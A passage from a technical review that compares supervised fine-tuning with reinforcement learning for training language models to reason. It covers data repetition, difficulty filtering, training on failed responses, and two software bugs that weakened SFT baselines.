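| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

Olmo3-7B did more than twice as well with 400 examples repeated 128 times as with 51,200 examples seen once. The two Qwen models also benefited from repetition, but their performance fell when the examples were repeated too many times.

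The contradiction is probably smaller than it looks. Even with a limit of 30,000 tokens, Olmo3-7B finished its response in only 24% of attempts after one epoch, compared with 89% after 32 epochs. A model that never finishes can't give a final answer, so much of the improvement may come from learning to stop. The two studies also reduced their data differently. Kopiczko and colleagues cut the number of prompts, while most of the runs by Hou and colleagues kept the prompts and cut the number of responses to each. Kopiczko and colleagues trained on a broad dataset and tested mainly mathematics and science, whereas Hou and colleagues trained only on mathematics and tested other subjects.

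For this reason, prompts and responses per prompt need separate counts. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), which describes a model for mathematics and programming, treats them as two ways to enlarge an SFT set. Adding prompts covers more kinds of problems, while adding responses shows different ways to solve the same problem. In *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), a training recipe for reasoning about images and text, going from one to eight verified answers per question raised the average benchmark score from 50.5 to 55.2. Each model in that study trained until convergence, so the models with more data probably also trained longer.

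More data doesn't always help, however. Kopiczko and colleagues also trained Olmo3-7B on solutions from two models of different sizes and measured how often at least one of several attempts at a problem was correct. Quadrupling the training budget raised the best score from 55.0% to 66.6% with solutions from Qwen3-8B, but the same increase lowered it from 54.0% to 49.5% with solutions from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B. As in the study by Hou and colleagues, the value of extra data depended on its source.

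### Rare solution methods

Hou and colleagues think larger datasets help because they contain more rare ways of solving problems. They used Qwen3-32B to label the methods in each response and found 138, from modular arithmetic to proof by contradiction. A few methods were very common and many were rare. They counted a method as covered if it appeared at least 100 times in a dataset. The rollouts from the RL run covered 137 methods. A set with eight responses per prompt from the RL-trained model covered 132, and a set with one response per prompt covered 101.

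Part of that increase is automatic because the threshold is a fixed number of responses. A method that appears in 0.3% of responses will turn up about 44 times among 14,512 responses and about 415 times among 138,264, so it would count as missing from the first set and present in the second even though its share is the same. But the larger set is also more likely to show a rare method applied to any particular problem. If 5% of solutions to a problem use a certain method, one sampled solution has a 5% chance of showing it, and eight have a 34% chance of showing it at least once.

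An additional experiment tested whether the rare methods themselves affect the model. Hou and colleagues sampled more responses from the RL-trained model, kept only those whose methods were among the common ones, and ran SFT on them. Then they counted how often the trained model used rare methods on two general-reasoning benchmarks:

| Benchmark and responses counted | SFT with fewer rare methods | SFT on the usual data |
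|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, all responses | 455 | 550 |
| MMLU-Pro, correct responses | 40 | 108 |
| MMLU-Pro+, all responses | 431 | 589 |
| MMLU-Pro+, correct responses | 21 | 84 |

The model trained on the usual data used rare methods somewhat more often and gave far more correct answers when it did. This supports a causal link between the methods in the training data and the methods the model later uses. It is weaker evidence about generalization overall, because a few hundred uses on two benchmarks may not explain a five-point rise in the average over twelve benchmarks.

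### A theorem about coverage

Hou and colleagues also prove that missing solution methods can make SFT generalize worse than RL in a highly simplified setting. Each of $L$ questions has $K$ correct answers, which stand for different methods. A prompt contains clues mixed with filler, and each clue points to one of the answers. The model is a single attention layer that already links every clue to its answer, and training changes only how strongly the layer weights each clue. SFT and RL both start with these weights at zero and take one large gradient step.

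The SFT data for each question contain one common answer and many rare ones. Let $p$ be the share of a question's training answers that use a given method. In training, a prompt can contain clues to all $K$ methods, and any of the $K$ answers is correct. Each OOD prompt contains clues to only one method, so only one answer is correct. When $K$ is very large compared with $L$, and the prompts are much longer still, the theorem gives these results:

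| Training | Condition on the method tested | OOD result |
|---|---|---|
| RL | None | Chance of error on the order of $1/K^3$ |
| SFT | $p \ge 1/\log K$ | Chance of error on the order of $1/K^3$ |
| SFT | $p \le 1/K$ | Chance of a correct answer at most 1/2 |

On the training questions, both methods reduce the chance of a wrong answer to below $\log(K)/K$. A test on familiar problems would therefore show no difference between them, which matches the similar mathematics scores in the experiments.

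RL's success in the theorem depends heavily on its starting point. All the weights start at zero, so the model gives every correct answer about the same probability. RL also follows the exact average reward instead of sampling responses, so it raises the probability of all $K$ correct answers equally and never misses a rare one. A real language model starts with strong preferences among solution methods, and RL on sampled responses tends to reinforce the ones the model already favors. The theorem leaves out this tendency, which could stop RL from learning rare methods.

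The SFT result also shows only that SFT can generalize to a few well-represented methods per question. The shares for each question add up to one, so at most $\log K$ of its $K$ methods can reach $1/\log K$. With $K = 100$ and natural logarithms, the threshold is about 22%, and no more than four methods can meet it. The theorem doesn't cover shares between 1% and 22%, so it doesn't show that SFT would match RL on all 100 methods.

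The size of the dataset does not appear in the theorem either, which uses the average SFT loss over the whole distribution. Sampling more responses from the same author does not change the expected value of $p$. The theorem therefore supports changing the mix of methods more directly than it supports collecting more data.

### Many solutions from an outside source

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful comparison because its SFT solutions didn't come from an RL-trained version of the same model. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens, saving checkpoints during training, and applied SFT and RL separately to each checkpoint. Both methods used mathematics problems from OpenMathInstruct, which has an average of 23 solutions per problem.

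One version of SFT used one random solution per problem, and another used every solution. RL used only the final answers. It sampled 32 rollouts per prompt in each of ten epochs, or 320 per problem. The researchers trained every model until its results stopped improving, so they did not match the methods on computation or number of responses.

On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, from 10 billion pre-training tokens onward, RL beat single-solution SFT on pass@1 and did about as well on pass@8 and pass@32. When SFT had all the solutions, it roughly matched RL on pass@1 and beat it on pass@8 and pass@32. The RL runs were the same in both comparisons, so the number of SFT solutions alone changed which method looked better, even though RL had learned from about 14 times as many different responses per problem.

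On harder problems similar to those in the MATH dataset, RL did worse than SFT even when SFT had only one solution per problem. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics-heavy text to pre-training made RL perform as well as SFT, but using a 4-billion-parameter model didn't. A comparison can therefore favor either method, depending on what the base model learned in pre-training.

Training on more solutions didn't prevent forgetting. On six benchmarks outside mathematics, both kinds of SFT lost 4 to 8 points on average, while RL left the scores almost unchanged. Hou and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger SFT sets improved performance outside mathematics. The reason for the difference is hard to identify because the base models and benchmarks were very different, but a plausible one is that the solutions came from an outside source.

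Bansal and colleagues also found that the number of rollouts in an RL run can be a poor measure of how much the model learns. They trained a model on 10,000 easy problems with either 5 or 64 rollouts per prompt, then did the same with 10,000 hard problems. The final scores were similar with 5 and 64 rollouts, though 64 took fewer training steps and 5 took less computation. If both runs made the same number of passes over the prompts, an SFT set that matched all the rollouts would be nearly 13 times larger for the 64-rollout run, even though RL reached similar scores in both.

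Random seeds strongly affected RL results for the earliest checkpoints. At 4 billion pre-training tokens, two RL runs that differed only in their seed had nearly identical rewards during training, but one improved substantially on GSM8K while the other gained little on pass@1 and got worse on pass@32. Bansal and colleagues report the successful runs in their main results for these checkpoints. The problem disappeared by 10 billion tokens, and Qwen2.5-7B was pre-trained on far more than that, so the study by Hou and colleagues may not have the same weakness. Still, a single run can be misleading even when its training curve looks normal.

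### The same problems with different budgets

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared SFT and RL on vision-language models and describe the training data as identical, with up to 50,000 samples. More precisely, the SFT set had about 50,000 samples and the RL set about 30,000, both from the same collection of visual reasoning problems. Two larger Qwen models wrote the SFT solutions, and a checker removed the wrong ones. The scores are averages over four benchmarks of visual mathematics:

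| Model | Before training | SFT | GRPO | DAPO's variant of GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3 | 33.0 | 31.4 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1 | 47.7 | 45.7 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5 | 49.6 | 47.8 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9 | 53.6 | 54.2 | 56.0 |

SFT beat GRPO on the three weaker models and lost to it on the strongest. Yu and colleagues attribute this to weak models producing few correct rollouts, which leaves RL with little to learn from.

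SFT and RL used very different amounts of data, but neither had more by every measure. SFT had more problems and trained on 150,000 examples over three epochs. RL had fewer problems but sampled ten rollouts for each over two epochs, or about 600,000 in all. SFT also had complete solutions, some from a 32-billion-parameter model, while RL had only final answers to check against.

SFT and RL did about equally well on five visual benchmarks that didn't focus on reasoning. On text-only tests, SFT on Qwen2.5-VL-7B did slightly better than GRPO. These results are evidence against a general rule that RL transfers better, but they depend on the source of the SFT data. When Yu and colleagues switched from solutions by Qwen models to solutions from a less similar source, the model's performance on other benchmarks dropped more.

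They claim that SFT on 2,000 samples does about as well as GRPO on 20,000. Needing fewer samples is an advantage if problems are scarce and a stronger model can solve them. But the two methods didn't get equal amounts of training. SFT made ten passes over its 2,000 samples, or 20,000 examples in total. GRPO ran for 200 steps regardless of dataset size, with a batch size of 512 and ten rollouts per prompt. If the batch size counts prompts, that is about a million rollouts.

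The fixed number of steps also affects GRPO's results on small datasets. On the same reading of the batch size, a run with 1,000 prompts would use each prompt about 100 times, and a run with 20,000 about 5 times. Yu and colleagues found that accuracy in the runs with 5,000 and 10,000 prompts rose at first and then fell, even as the training reward kept rising. They see this as a sign that GRPO overfits to its reward. Repeating the same prompts so often may be part of the cause. If so, stopping earlier could have improved GRPO's results on small datasets.

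## Matching difficulty and testing what the algorithm adds

SFT and RL runs with the same prompts, and even the same number of responses, can still learn from problems of different difficulty. GRPO in effect skips prompts that the model always or never solves, while SFT learns from every prompt that has a response. In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, Lu, Feng and colleagues propose that RL generalizes better because of this implicit filtering. If so, SFT should generalize as well as GRPO when trained without those prompts.

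Two studies from 2026 compared SFT on filtered data with GRPO and reached opposite conclusions. In February, Lu and colleagues reported that filtered SFT did better than GRPO. In October, Chaudhry's *Is It RL or Data?* reported that filtering didn't help SFT and that GRPO stayed well ahead.

### Sorting prompts by pass rate

To build a filtered SFT set, a researcher samples several responses per prompt from the model to be trained, using the same temperature and length limit as in the RL run, and checks the answers. Lu and colleagues sample eight responses and call a prompt easy if all are correct, hard if all are wrong, and medium otherwise. The researcher then drops the hard prompts, or both the hard and the easy ones, and runs ordinary SFT on the rest.

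Eight samples per prompt sort prompts by difficulty only roughly. If the model solves a prompt with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ independent tries succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. *TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to describe how often RL has a success to learn from. Eight tries give a mixture of right and wrong answers with probability $1-p^8-(1-p)^8$.

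| True pass rate | Sorted as hard | Sorted as medium | Sorted as easy | No success in 192 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 8% | 0% | 15% |
| 5% | 66% | 34% | 0% | under 0.1% |
| 20% | 17% | 83% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 99% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 95% | 0% | 34% | 66% | 0% |

The last column matters because an RL run normally samples the same prompt many times. In two of Chaudhry's three GRPO settings, each prompt got an average of 192 rollouts, in 24 groups of eight. A prompt with a pass rate of 1% would probably produce at least one success over 192 rollouts, but a filter based on eight samples would almost certainly have removed it. The pass rate also changes as the model improves. A filter applied once, before training, is therefore stricter on hard prompts than GRPO's own filter.

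Filtering again during training reduces this problem. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) describes RL data for an agent that plans its steps. The first version kept questions that the model solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts. The second version started from a stronger model and kept questions solved in 1 to 6 of 8 attempts. It also used intermediate checkpoints to filter the remaining questions during training.

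GRPO's own filter also lets through some prompts that harm training. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports GRPO runs on easy, medium and hard subsets of mathematics problems. Medium problems helped the most and hard ones the least, and a mixture of easy and medium problems did better than the full dataset. The occasional correct answers to hard problems were sometimes lucky guesses. In one example, the model gave the correct number for a geometry question without any reasoning. GRPO can strongly reinforce such guesses because it gives a large weight to a lone success.

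### Filtered SFT on images

Lu and colleagues trained two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on two tasks. For image classification, they trained on 10,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet categories and used ImageNet-R (artistic renditions of objects) and ImageNet-A (natural photographs that mislead classifiers) as OOD tests. The second task was visual grounding, in which the model gives the coordinates of a box around the object that a phrase describes. For this task, they trained on 10,000 examples from RefCOCO and used Ref-L4 and Lisa as OOD tests. The SFT responses were the category names and box coordinates that the datasets provide as labels.

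All the runs started from a checkpoint that had already trained on 400 examples. Lu and colleagues ran SFT separately on easy, medium and hard examples, after cutting the three subsets to the size of the smallest, for 100 steps each. The 7B model's accuracies, in percent, were:

| SFT data | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | RefCOCO | Ref-L4 | Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting checkpoint) | 78.26 | 57.32 | 41.13 | 85.04 | 69.25 | 68.70 |
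| Easy | 79.22 | 59.37 | 42.16 | 86.02 | 70.73 | 70.27 |
| Medium | 85.52 | 58.67 | 42.49 | 87.05 | 71.32 | 69.84 |
| Hard | 85.34 | 43.25 | 34.93 | 86.54 | 69.68 | 67.73 |

Hard and medium examples improved accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs by almost the same amount. But SFT on hard examples lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R by 14.07 points, while SFT on medium examples raised it by 1.35. The 3B model also lost 9.34 points on ImageNet-R after training on hard examples. In visual grounding, hard examples changed the 7B model's two OOD scores by less than a point, so the evidence for serious damage comes mainly from classification.

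Hard examples made up 13.5% of the full training set, but a 5% share was enough to lower the 7B model's accuracy by 3.74 points on ImageNet-R and 2.51 on ImageNet-A, compared with SFT on easy and medium examples alone. Lu and colleagues also found that hard examples produced larger gradients throughout training, so a small number of them could have a disproportionate effect on the model.

They then compared filtered SFT with GRPO. All the models trained for 600 steps with 16 prompts per step, and GRPO sampled eight responses to each prompt. The OOD columns average the four OOD tests:

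| Training | 3B, ImageNet | 3B, OOD average | 7B, ImageNet | 7B, OOD average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 76.62 | 57.69 | 78.26 | 59.10 |
| SFT on everything | 91.88 | 56.50 | 93.70 | 57.62 |
| GRPO on everything | 89.30 | 58.31 | 90.80 | 59.48 |
| SFT on medium | 90.18 | 59.02 | 92.22 | 60.41 |
| SFT on easy and medium | 89.38 | 59.44 | 91.44 | 61.10 |

(The paper prints 62.10 for the last figure, but the four scores behind it average 61.10.)

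With the hard examples removed, SFT beat GRPO by 1.1 points on the smaller model and 1.6 on the larger one. GRPO also took 4.9 times as long on ImageNet and 3.2 times as long on RefCOCO, even when SFT's time included sorting the examples.

GRPO improved OOD performance by only about half a point over the starting checkpoint. Much of the gap between GRPO and ordinary SFT arose because SFT lowered OOD performance, and filtering prevented most of that decline. On ImageNet-R, the 7B model fell from 57.32% to 49.58% with ordinary SFT, 51.38% with GRPO and 55.90% with SFT on easy and medium examples.

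The lead over GRPO is also small enough to depend on the settings. GRPO did best on Lisa with both models. Most of these runs trained only a small set of adapter weights (LoRA). When Lu and colleagues trained all the weights of the 3B model, GRPO scored 50.6% on ImageNet-R, compared with 45.0% for SFT on medium examples. GRPO's accuracy on that test dropped sharply between steps 300 and 400 of the 7B run, so a different stopping point might have changed the comparison. Lu and colleagues don't report how much the results vary across random seeds.

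In a further experiment, Lu and colleagues trained on written reasoning instead of short labels, using 6,400 correct solutions that GLM-4.5 wrote for school-level problems. Over six benchmarks, the 7B model averaged 55.32% after SFT on the medium problems and 53.88% after SFT on all the problems. GRPO reached 53.12%, almost the same as SFT on the model's own correct responses (53.20%), so it had no advantage over SFT on these problems.

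### The counting task

Chaudhry's study builds on an experiment about RL alone. Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Less*, wrote programs that generate problems along with their answers. A counting problem might ask for the even numbers from 1 to 100 that are also divisible by 3, and how many there are (16). The other two tasks involved graphs and positions on a grid. Ten language models tried every problem once, and a problem counted as easy if at least 67% of them solved it. Bauer and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on either easy problems or an even mixture of easy, medium and hard ones. The test accuracies, in percent, were:

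| Task and difficulty of the training problems | Untrained model | 100 problems | 200 problems | 500 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, easy | 31.3 | 21.9 | 40.0 | 44.2 |
| Counting, mixed | 31.3 | 44.2 | 43.4 | 35.5 |
| Graphs, easy | 29.4 | 33.3 | 32.9 | 36.5 |
| Graphs, mixed | 29.4 | 29.1 | 32.7 | 34.0 |
| Grid, easy | 26.1 | 49.9 | 56.7 | 53.1 |
| Grid, mixed | 26.1 | 56.6 | 54.3 | 55.7 |

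On the counting task, 100 mixed problems worked as well as 500 easy ones, which is the basis for the claim that mixed data can be five times as sample-efficient. This result is fragile because each figure comes from one training run, and the run on 100 easy counting problems became unstable and ended with a lower score than the untrained model. On the graph task, easy problems worked better than mixed ones at every dataset size. The number of training steps was also fixed for each task, so a model trained on 100 problems saw each one five times as often as a model trained on 500.

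Bauer and colleagues had no SFT runs, so they couldn't tell whether mixed difficulty helps RL in particular or any kind of training. Chaudhry set out to test this, along with the filtering hypothesis, on the counting task. The model was Qwen3-4B-Base, and its own pass rate over eight tries determined the difficulty of each problem. There were three sets of training prompts:

- **Easy:** 100 problems that the model solved at least six times out of eight.
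- **Mixed:** 33 easy problems, 33 that it solved two to five times, and 34 hard ones that it solved once or never.
- **Curated:** the 73 problems from the mixed set that it solved between one and seven times, which matches Lu and colleagues' definition of medium.

Chaudhry trained on each set with both GRPO and rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), for a total of six arms, and ran each arm with three seeds. For RFT, the base model generated 192 responses to every prompt before training began, and after removing exact duplicates, Chaudhry used the correct responses for SFT. On the easy and mixed sets, this gave RFT and GRPO 19,200 rollouts each. To avoid a weak baseline, Chaudhry tried nine combinations of learning rate and number of epochs for each RFT arm, but did not tune GRPO and took its settings largely from Bauer and colleagues.

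| Method and prompts | Rollouts | Training tokens (millions) | Update steps | Test accuracy (%) | Cut off (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | none | none | none | 67.3 | 4.3 |
| RFT, easy | 19,200 | 47.2 | 6,920 | 65.9 | 2.4 |
| RFT, mixed | 19,200 | 15.9 | 1,992 | 69.6 | 2.0 |
| RFT, curated | 14,016 | 13.4 | 1,664 | 66.9 | 3.1 |
| GRPO, easy | 19,200 | 12.4 | 300 | 74.3 | 3.0 |
| GRPO, mixed | 19,200 | 23.0 | 300 | 78.8 | 8.7 |
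| GRPO, curated | 19,200 | 20.6 | 300 | 77.8 | 7.6 |

GRPO led by 8.4 points on the easy prompts, 9.2 on the mixed ones and 10.9 on the curated ones. Chaudhry had registered the hypotheses, predictions and criterion for success before training. A difference counted if it was more than twice the standard deviation across seeds and had the same sign on a harder out-of-distribution test. All three leads met this criterion, but Chaudhry had registered only the curated comparison and added the other two after seeing the test results.

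The two methods used unequal numbers of rollouts only in the registered comparison, where RFT had samples for just 73 prompts while GRPO still drew 19,200 rollouts. GRPO's lead was nearly as large on the other two prompt sets, where the numbers were equal, so the extra rollouts are unlikely to be the main reason for it. Training tokens and update steps differed on all three sets. On the easy prompts, RFT trained on almost four times as many tokens as GRPO and still did worse, while on the mixed prompts GRPO trained on about 45% more tokens than RFT. RFT always took more update steps, but each used 16 responses, compared with 64 for GRPO.

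Chaudhry had predicted that filtering would let RFT recover most of GRPO's advantage, but RFT scored 2.7 points lower on the curated prompts than on the mixed ones. The drop may mean little, because running the same model on a different machine changed its test accuracy by up to 2.3 points. Filtering also made little difference to GRPO (−1.0 point), as the hypothesis predicts. On the mixed prompts, 26–29% of GRPO's groups gave no gradient in the first 25 steps and 61–70% gave none in the last 25, so GRPO was already doing much of the filtering itself.

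RFT scored 3.7 points higher with prompts of mixed difficulty than with easy prompts, so the benefit doesn't seem to be specific to RL. GRPO gained slightly more, 4.4 points, but this didn't meet the criterion because its three runs on easy prompts varied so much (from 70.0% to 77.7%). None of those runs collapsed, unlike the one by Bauer and colleagues.

### Checks on GRPO's lead

GRPO made the model write longer responses, and any response that reached the limit of 4,352 tokens scored zero. This could have made GRPO look worse than it was. Chaudhry also calculated the result least favorable to GRPO, counting every cut-off RFT response as correct and every cut-off GRPO response as wrong. GRPO still led RFT by 6.0 to 7.8 points on the three sets.

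The OOD test is much less reliable because 20–55% of GRPO's responses hit the length limit, and Chaudhry draws no conclusions from it. In a later check with twice the limit, GRPO's lead on the curated prompts grew to 15.0 points on the main test and 11.5 on the OOD test. This suggests that the original limit made GRPO's improvement look smaller than it was, although some OOD responses still hit the doubled limit.

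Two more GRPO runs on the mixed prompts tested whether GRPO's gain depended on rewarding correct answers. Test accuracy was 63.7% with a reward for stating any final answer, right or wrong, and 47.7% with a random reward. The run with the normal reward and the same seed reached 78.7%, so the gain did depend on correct feedback. Each control had a single seed, but the differences are large.

These figures are for greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token. With random sampling, the base model's accuracy was only 42.5%, and RFT raised it to between 51.2% and 54.4%. However, training with only the format reward raised it to 60.3%, so RFT may mostly have taught the model to finish its responses and state an answer clearly. Under greedy decoding, RFT hardly improved on the base model, so GRPO's lead over RFT is about as large as its gain over the base model.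 The experiment therefore shows that this RFT recipe failed, but it is weaker evidence about SFT in general. Hou and colleagues got SFT to match RL, though with data from a model already trained with RL.

GRPO made the model more likely to solve a problem on a single attempt, especially a hard problem. On the hard third of the test, the base model scored 29.0% with greedy decoding, the RFT models 23.3–29.7% and the GRPO models 40.7–58.0%. But GRPO didn't help the model solve problems it couldn't already solve. On 100 of the test problems, the base model's pass@64 was 98.0%, and the GRPO models scored 95.7–96.7%.

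### Why filtering helped in one study

The two studies disagree less about filtering than their conclusions suggest. Lu and colleagues found that filtering improved OOD performance but slightly reduced accuracy on familiar images. For example, keeping only the medium-difficulty examples lowered the 7B model's ImageNet accuracy by 1.5 points. Chaudhry's 2.7-point drop was also on familiar problems. On the OOD test, RFT scored 1.2 points higher with the curated prompts than with the mixed ones, but the uncertainty is far too large to count that as a gain.

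The filter may also have removed different things in the two cases. In Lu and colleagues' classification task, a hard example has a label that the model didn't produce in any of eight tries, so removing hard examples also removes the labels least like the model's own output. In RFT, the model wrote every response itself, so there are no such labels to remove, and a prompt it never solves adds nothing to the training set.

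Neither study tests this explanation, but some of the details fit it. The large gradients fit because we would expect them from labels to which the model gives low probability. The weaker effect on visual grounding fits too. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the right one enough, so even an easy example can have exact coordinates that the model never wrote. Sorting by difficulty therefore separates familiar labels from unfamiliar ones less cleanly. Earlier experiments on forgetting also found that training on text unlike the model's own does more damage to its other abilities.

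Chaudhry's filter mostly removed responses to easy problems. It dropped 7 problems that the model had solved every time and 20 counted as never solved, which shrank the RFT set from 7,961 responses to 6,653. The whole hard tier had supplied only 595 responses, so at least 713 of the 1,308 lost responses came from the problems that were always solved. Lu and colleagues got their best OOD results by keeping such problems. The filter also removed rare successes on hard problems, because the model had solved at least 15 of the 20 "never solved" problems at least once in the 192 samples.

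A rival explanation is that some of the hard images had wrong or ambiguous labels. Lu and colleagues suggest that hard examples may encourage overfitting to noisy patterns. Adding correct solutions from a stronger model to Chaudhry's hard problems could help separate these explanations. If SFT on those solutions lowered OOD performance and filtering reversed the decline, label errors couldn't be the cause.

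The studies also differ in their SFT data. Lu and colleagues used 10,000 labels, many of which contained information the model didn't have, and SFT beat GRPO on familiar images. Chaudhry's RFT used at most 100 problems and trained only on correct responses that the base model could already write, so it isn't surprising that GRPO looks better there.

### What could explain the rest of the gap

Chaudhry's RFT runs collected responses only once, while GRPO collected new ones at each of its 300 steps. To test how much this matters, Chaudhry ran an iterated version of RFT on the curated prompts. It had three rounds of 64 samples per prompt, and each round after the first sampled from the model trained in the previous one. The total was again 14,016 rollouts.

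Iterated RFT scored 70.1%, closing 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap. It closed the same share (29%) under random sampling. Some of this gain may have come from extra training, since iterated RFT took 1,963 steps instead of 1,664 and kept 7,828 correct responses instead of 6,653. The remaining 7.7 points could come from GRPO sampling new responses 300 times instead of 3, from its learning from failures, or from other differences such as its higher learning rate (five times RFT's on these prompts).

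Another possible explanation is the balance between easy and hard problems, a difference in the data that filtering doesn't remove. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) points out that taking the same number of samples for every prompt and keeping the correct ones skews the set toward easy prompts. With 192 samples, a problem the model solves 90% of the time supplies about 173 correct responses, and one it solves 5% of the time supplies about 10, so the first gets 18 times the weight of the second in SFT. In GRPO with groups of eight, the expected total weight on correct rollouts is only about 1.8 times as large for the first. In Chaudhry's mixed set, hard problems made up 34% of the prompts but only 7% of the RFT responses, and GRPO gained most on hard problems. Testing this by limiting the number of responses per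 prompt would take little compute, but Chaudhry didn't have enough to try it.

Other experiments suggest that frequent resampling can close most of the gap without training on incorrect responses. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics by sampling new responses at every iteration and keeping only the correct ones. Averaged over three benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 52.3% with this method, 56.1% when the method also used importance ratios and clipping like GRPO's, and 56.3% with GRPO itself. A smaller Llama model averaged 27.6% with the method including ratios and clipping, and 28.4% with GRPO.

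The correct-only method learned faster at first, then slowed as the model's responses became less varied, and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues had about 860,000 problems to draw on. With only 73, the model would repeat the same successes far more often, so losing variety might do more harm.

Xiong and colleagues also investigated why GRPO does better than plain REINFORCE, which in their version gives correct responses a reward of +1 and wrong ones −1. Dropping prompts with only wrong responses helped most, and they conclude that this filtering is GRPO's main advantage. That explanation seems incomplete, because subtracting the group's average reward also gives all-wrong prompts zero weight, yet that change alone didn't improve on plain REINFORCE.

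There is stronger evidence for the value of failures in Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They trained models on 7,500 mathematics problems using only the correct rollouts or only the wrong ones, sampled from the current model in both cases. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave these results on the MATH test:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
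|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 |
| Correct rollouts only | 74.1 | 91.2 |
| Wrong rollouts only | 75.7 | 96.9 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 |

Training on failures alone worked almost as well as GRPO on pass@1 and preserved pass@256. When training lowers the probability of a wrong token, the other tokens gain in proportion to how probable they already were, so the model can shift toward other plausible solutions without settling on one. The difference between training on correct and wrong rollouts was larger for Qwen3-4B in its mode without extended reasoning. Correct rollouts didn't improve that model at all, so fresh sampling was not enough by itself. Wrong rollouts alone brought it to 94.0% on MATH, about the same as GRPO's 93.9%.

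Failures are less useful when the model has little to fall back on. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, argue that GRPO is close to repeated SFT on fresh samples, provided that the SFT also lowers the probability of wrong responses. On Countdown, which the untrained models almost never solved, their test accuracies were:

| Training | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
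| Correct responses only | 44.01 | 53.57 |
| Wrong responses only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Both | 37.86 | 65.89 |
| GRPO | 37.73 | 71.43 |

Adding failures closed about two thirds of the gap between correct-only training and GRPO for the larger model, but correct-only training was the best method for the smaller one. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports a similar pattern across tasks. Training only on successes worked about as well as training only on failures when the model was already strong at a task, but it worked better on logic tasks where the model was weak.

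Chaudhry's base model solved 98 of 100 counting problems within 64 tries, so it resembles the strong models for which failures were useful. Training on failures could therefore plausibly account for part of the remaining 7.7 points. A direct test would be to run RFT on the same 73 prompts with new samples at every step, once with only the correct responses and once with the wrong ones too.

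## Finding faults in the baseline and the test

A gap between SFT and RL can come from faults in the training setup or the test, rather than from the data or the algorithm. A bug may keep part of the SFT data from affecting the model, or a poor learning rate may hold one method back. The scoring program may fail to recognize one model's answers, or the test may resemble what one model was trained on. These faults are worth ruling out early because most checks take far less computation than another RL run.

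### Two bugs in SFT software

Several recent papers proposed mixing SFT and RL in a single training stage, and reported better results in mathematics than SFT alone or SFT followed by RL. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, published in April 2026, Limozin, Durech and colleagues show that software bugs had weakened the SFT baselines many of these papers relied on.

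The first bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used library for training large models. A GPU often can't hold a whole batch of examples, so the software splits it into micro-batches, computes a gradient for each and adds the gradients up. Only then does the optimizer change the model's weights. To save GPU memory, DeepSpeed can run the optimizer on the CPU, which means copying the gradients there. An update should work like this:

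1. The GPU computes the gradient for the first micro-batch, and DeepSpeed copies it to the CPU.
2. The GPU adds the gradient of each later micro-batch, and DeepSpeed copies the new total.
3. The optimizer updates the weights using the total for the whole batch.

The faulty code made the copy only after the first micro-batch. The GPU kept adding up the later gradients correctly, but the total never reached the optimizer. With eight micro-batches, each update used only an eighth of the batch, and no error message appeared. The bug entered DeepSpeed in September 2024 and could affect any training framework that used this memory-saving option at its "Stage 1" or "Stage 2" setting, including OpenRLHF, TRL and Llama-Factory. The fix moves one line of code so that the copy happens after every micro-batch.

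The second bug is in how the software averages the loss. The usual SFT loss is an average over all the response tokens in a batch. The faulty code averages within each mini-batch and then averages those averages. Suppose one mini-batch has 100 response tokens with a mean loss of 2.0, and another has 900 with a mean loss of 1.0. The correct average is $(100 \times 2.0 + 900 \times 1.0)/1000 = 1.1$, but the faulty code gives 1.5 because each token in the smaller mini-batch gets nine times the weight of a token in the larger one. The same distortion arises when several GPUs each average their own part of the batch.

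This way of averaging comes from pre-training code, where it does no harm because every mini-batch has the same number of tokens. SFT responses vary in length, so the averaging distorts almost every training step. OpenRLHF, Llama-Factory and early versions of the verl framework all had this bug. The fix is to divide the total loss for the whole batch by its total number of tokens.

Limozin and colleagues measured the damage by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 mathematics problems with solutions from DeepSeek-R1. They ran each version with three random seeds and averaged the scores over five mathematics benchmarks and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning:

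| SFT software | Average score (%) | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 | 0.8 |
| OpenRLHF, loss averaging fixed | 49.1 | 0.9 |
| OpenRLHF, optimizer fixed | 53.4 | 0.4 |
| OpenRLHF, both fixed | 54.0 | 0.2 |
| verl | 53.8 | 0.1 |

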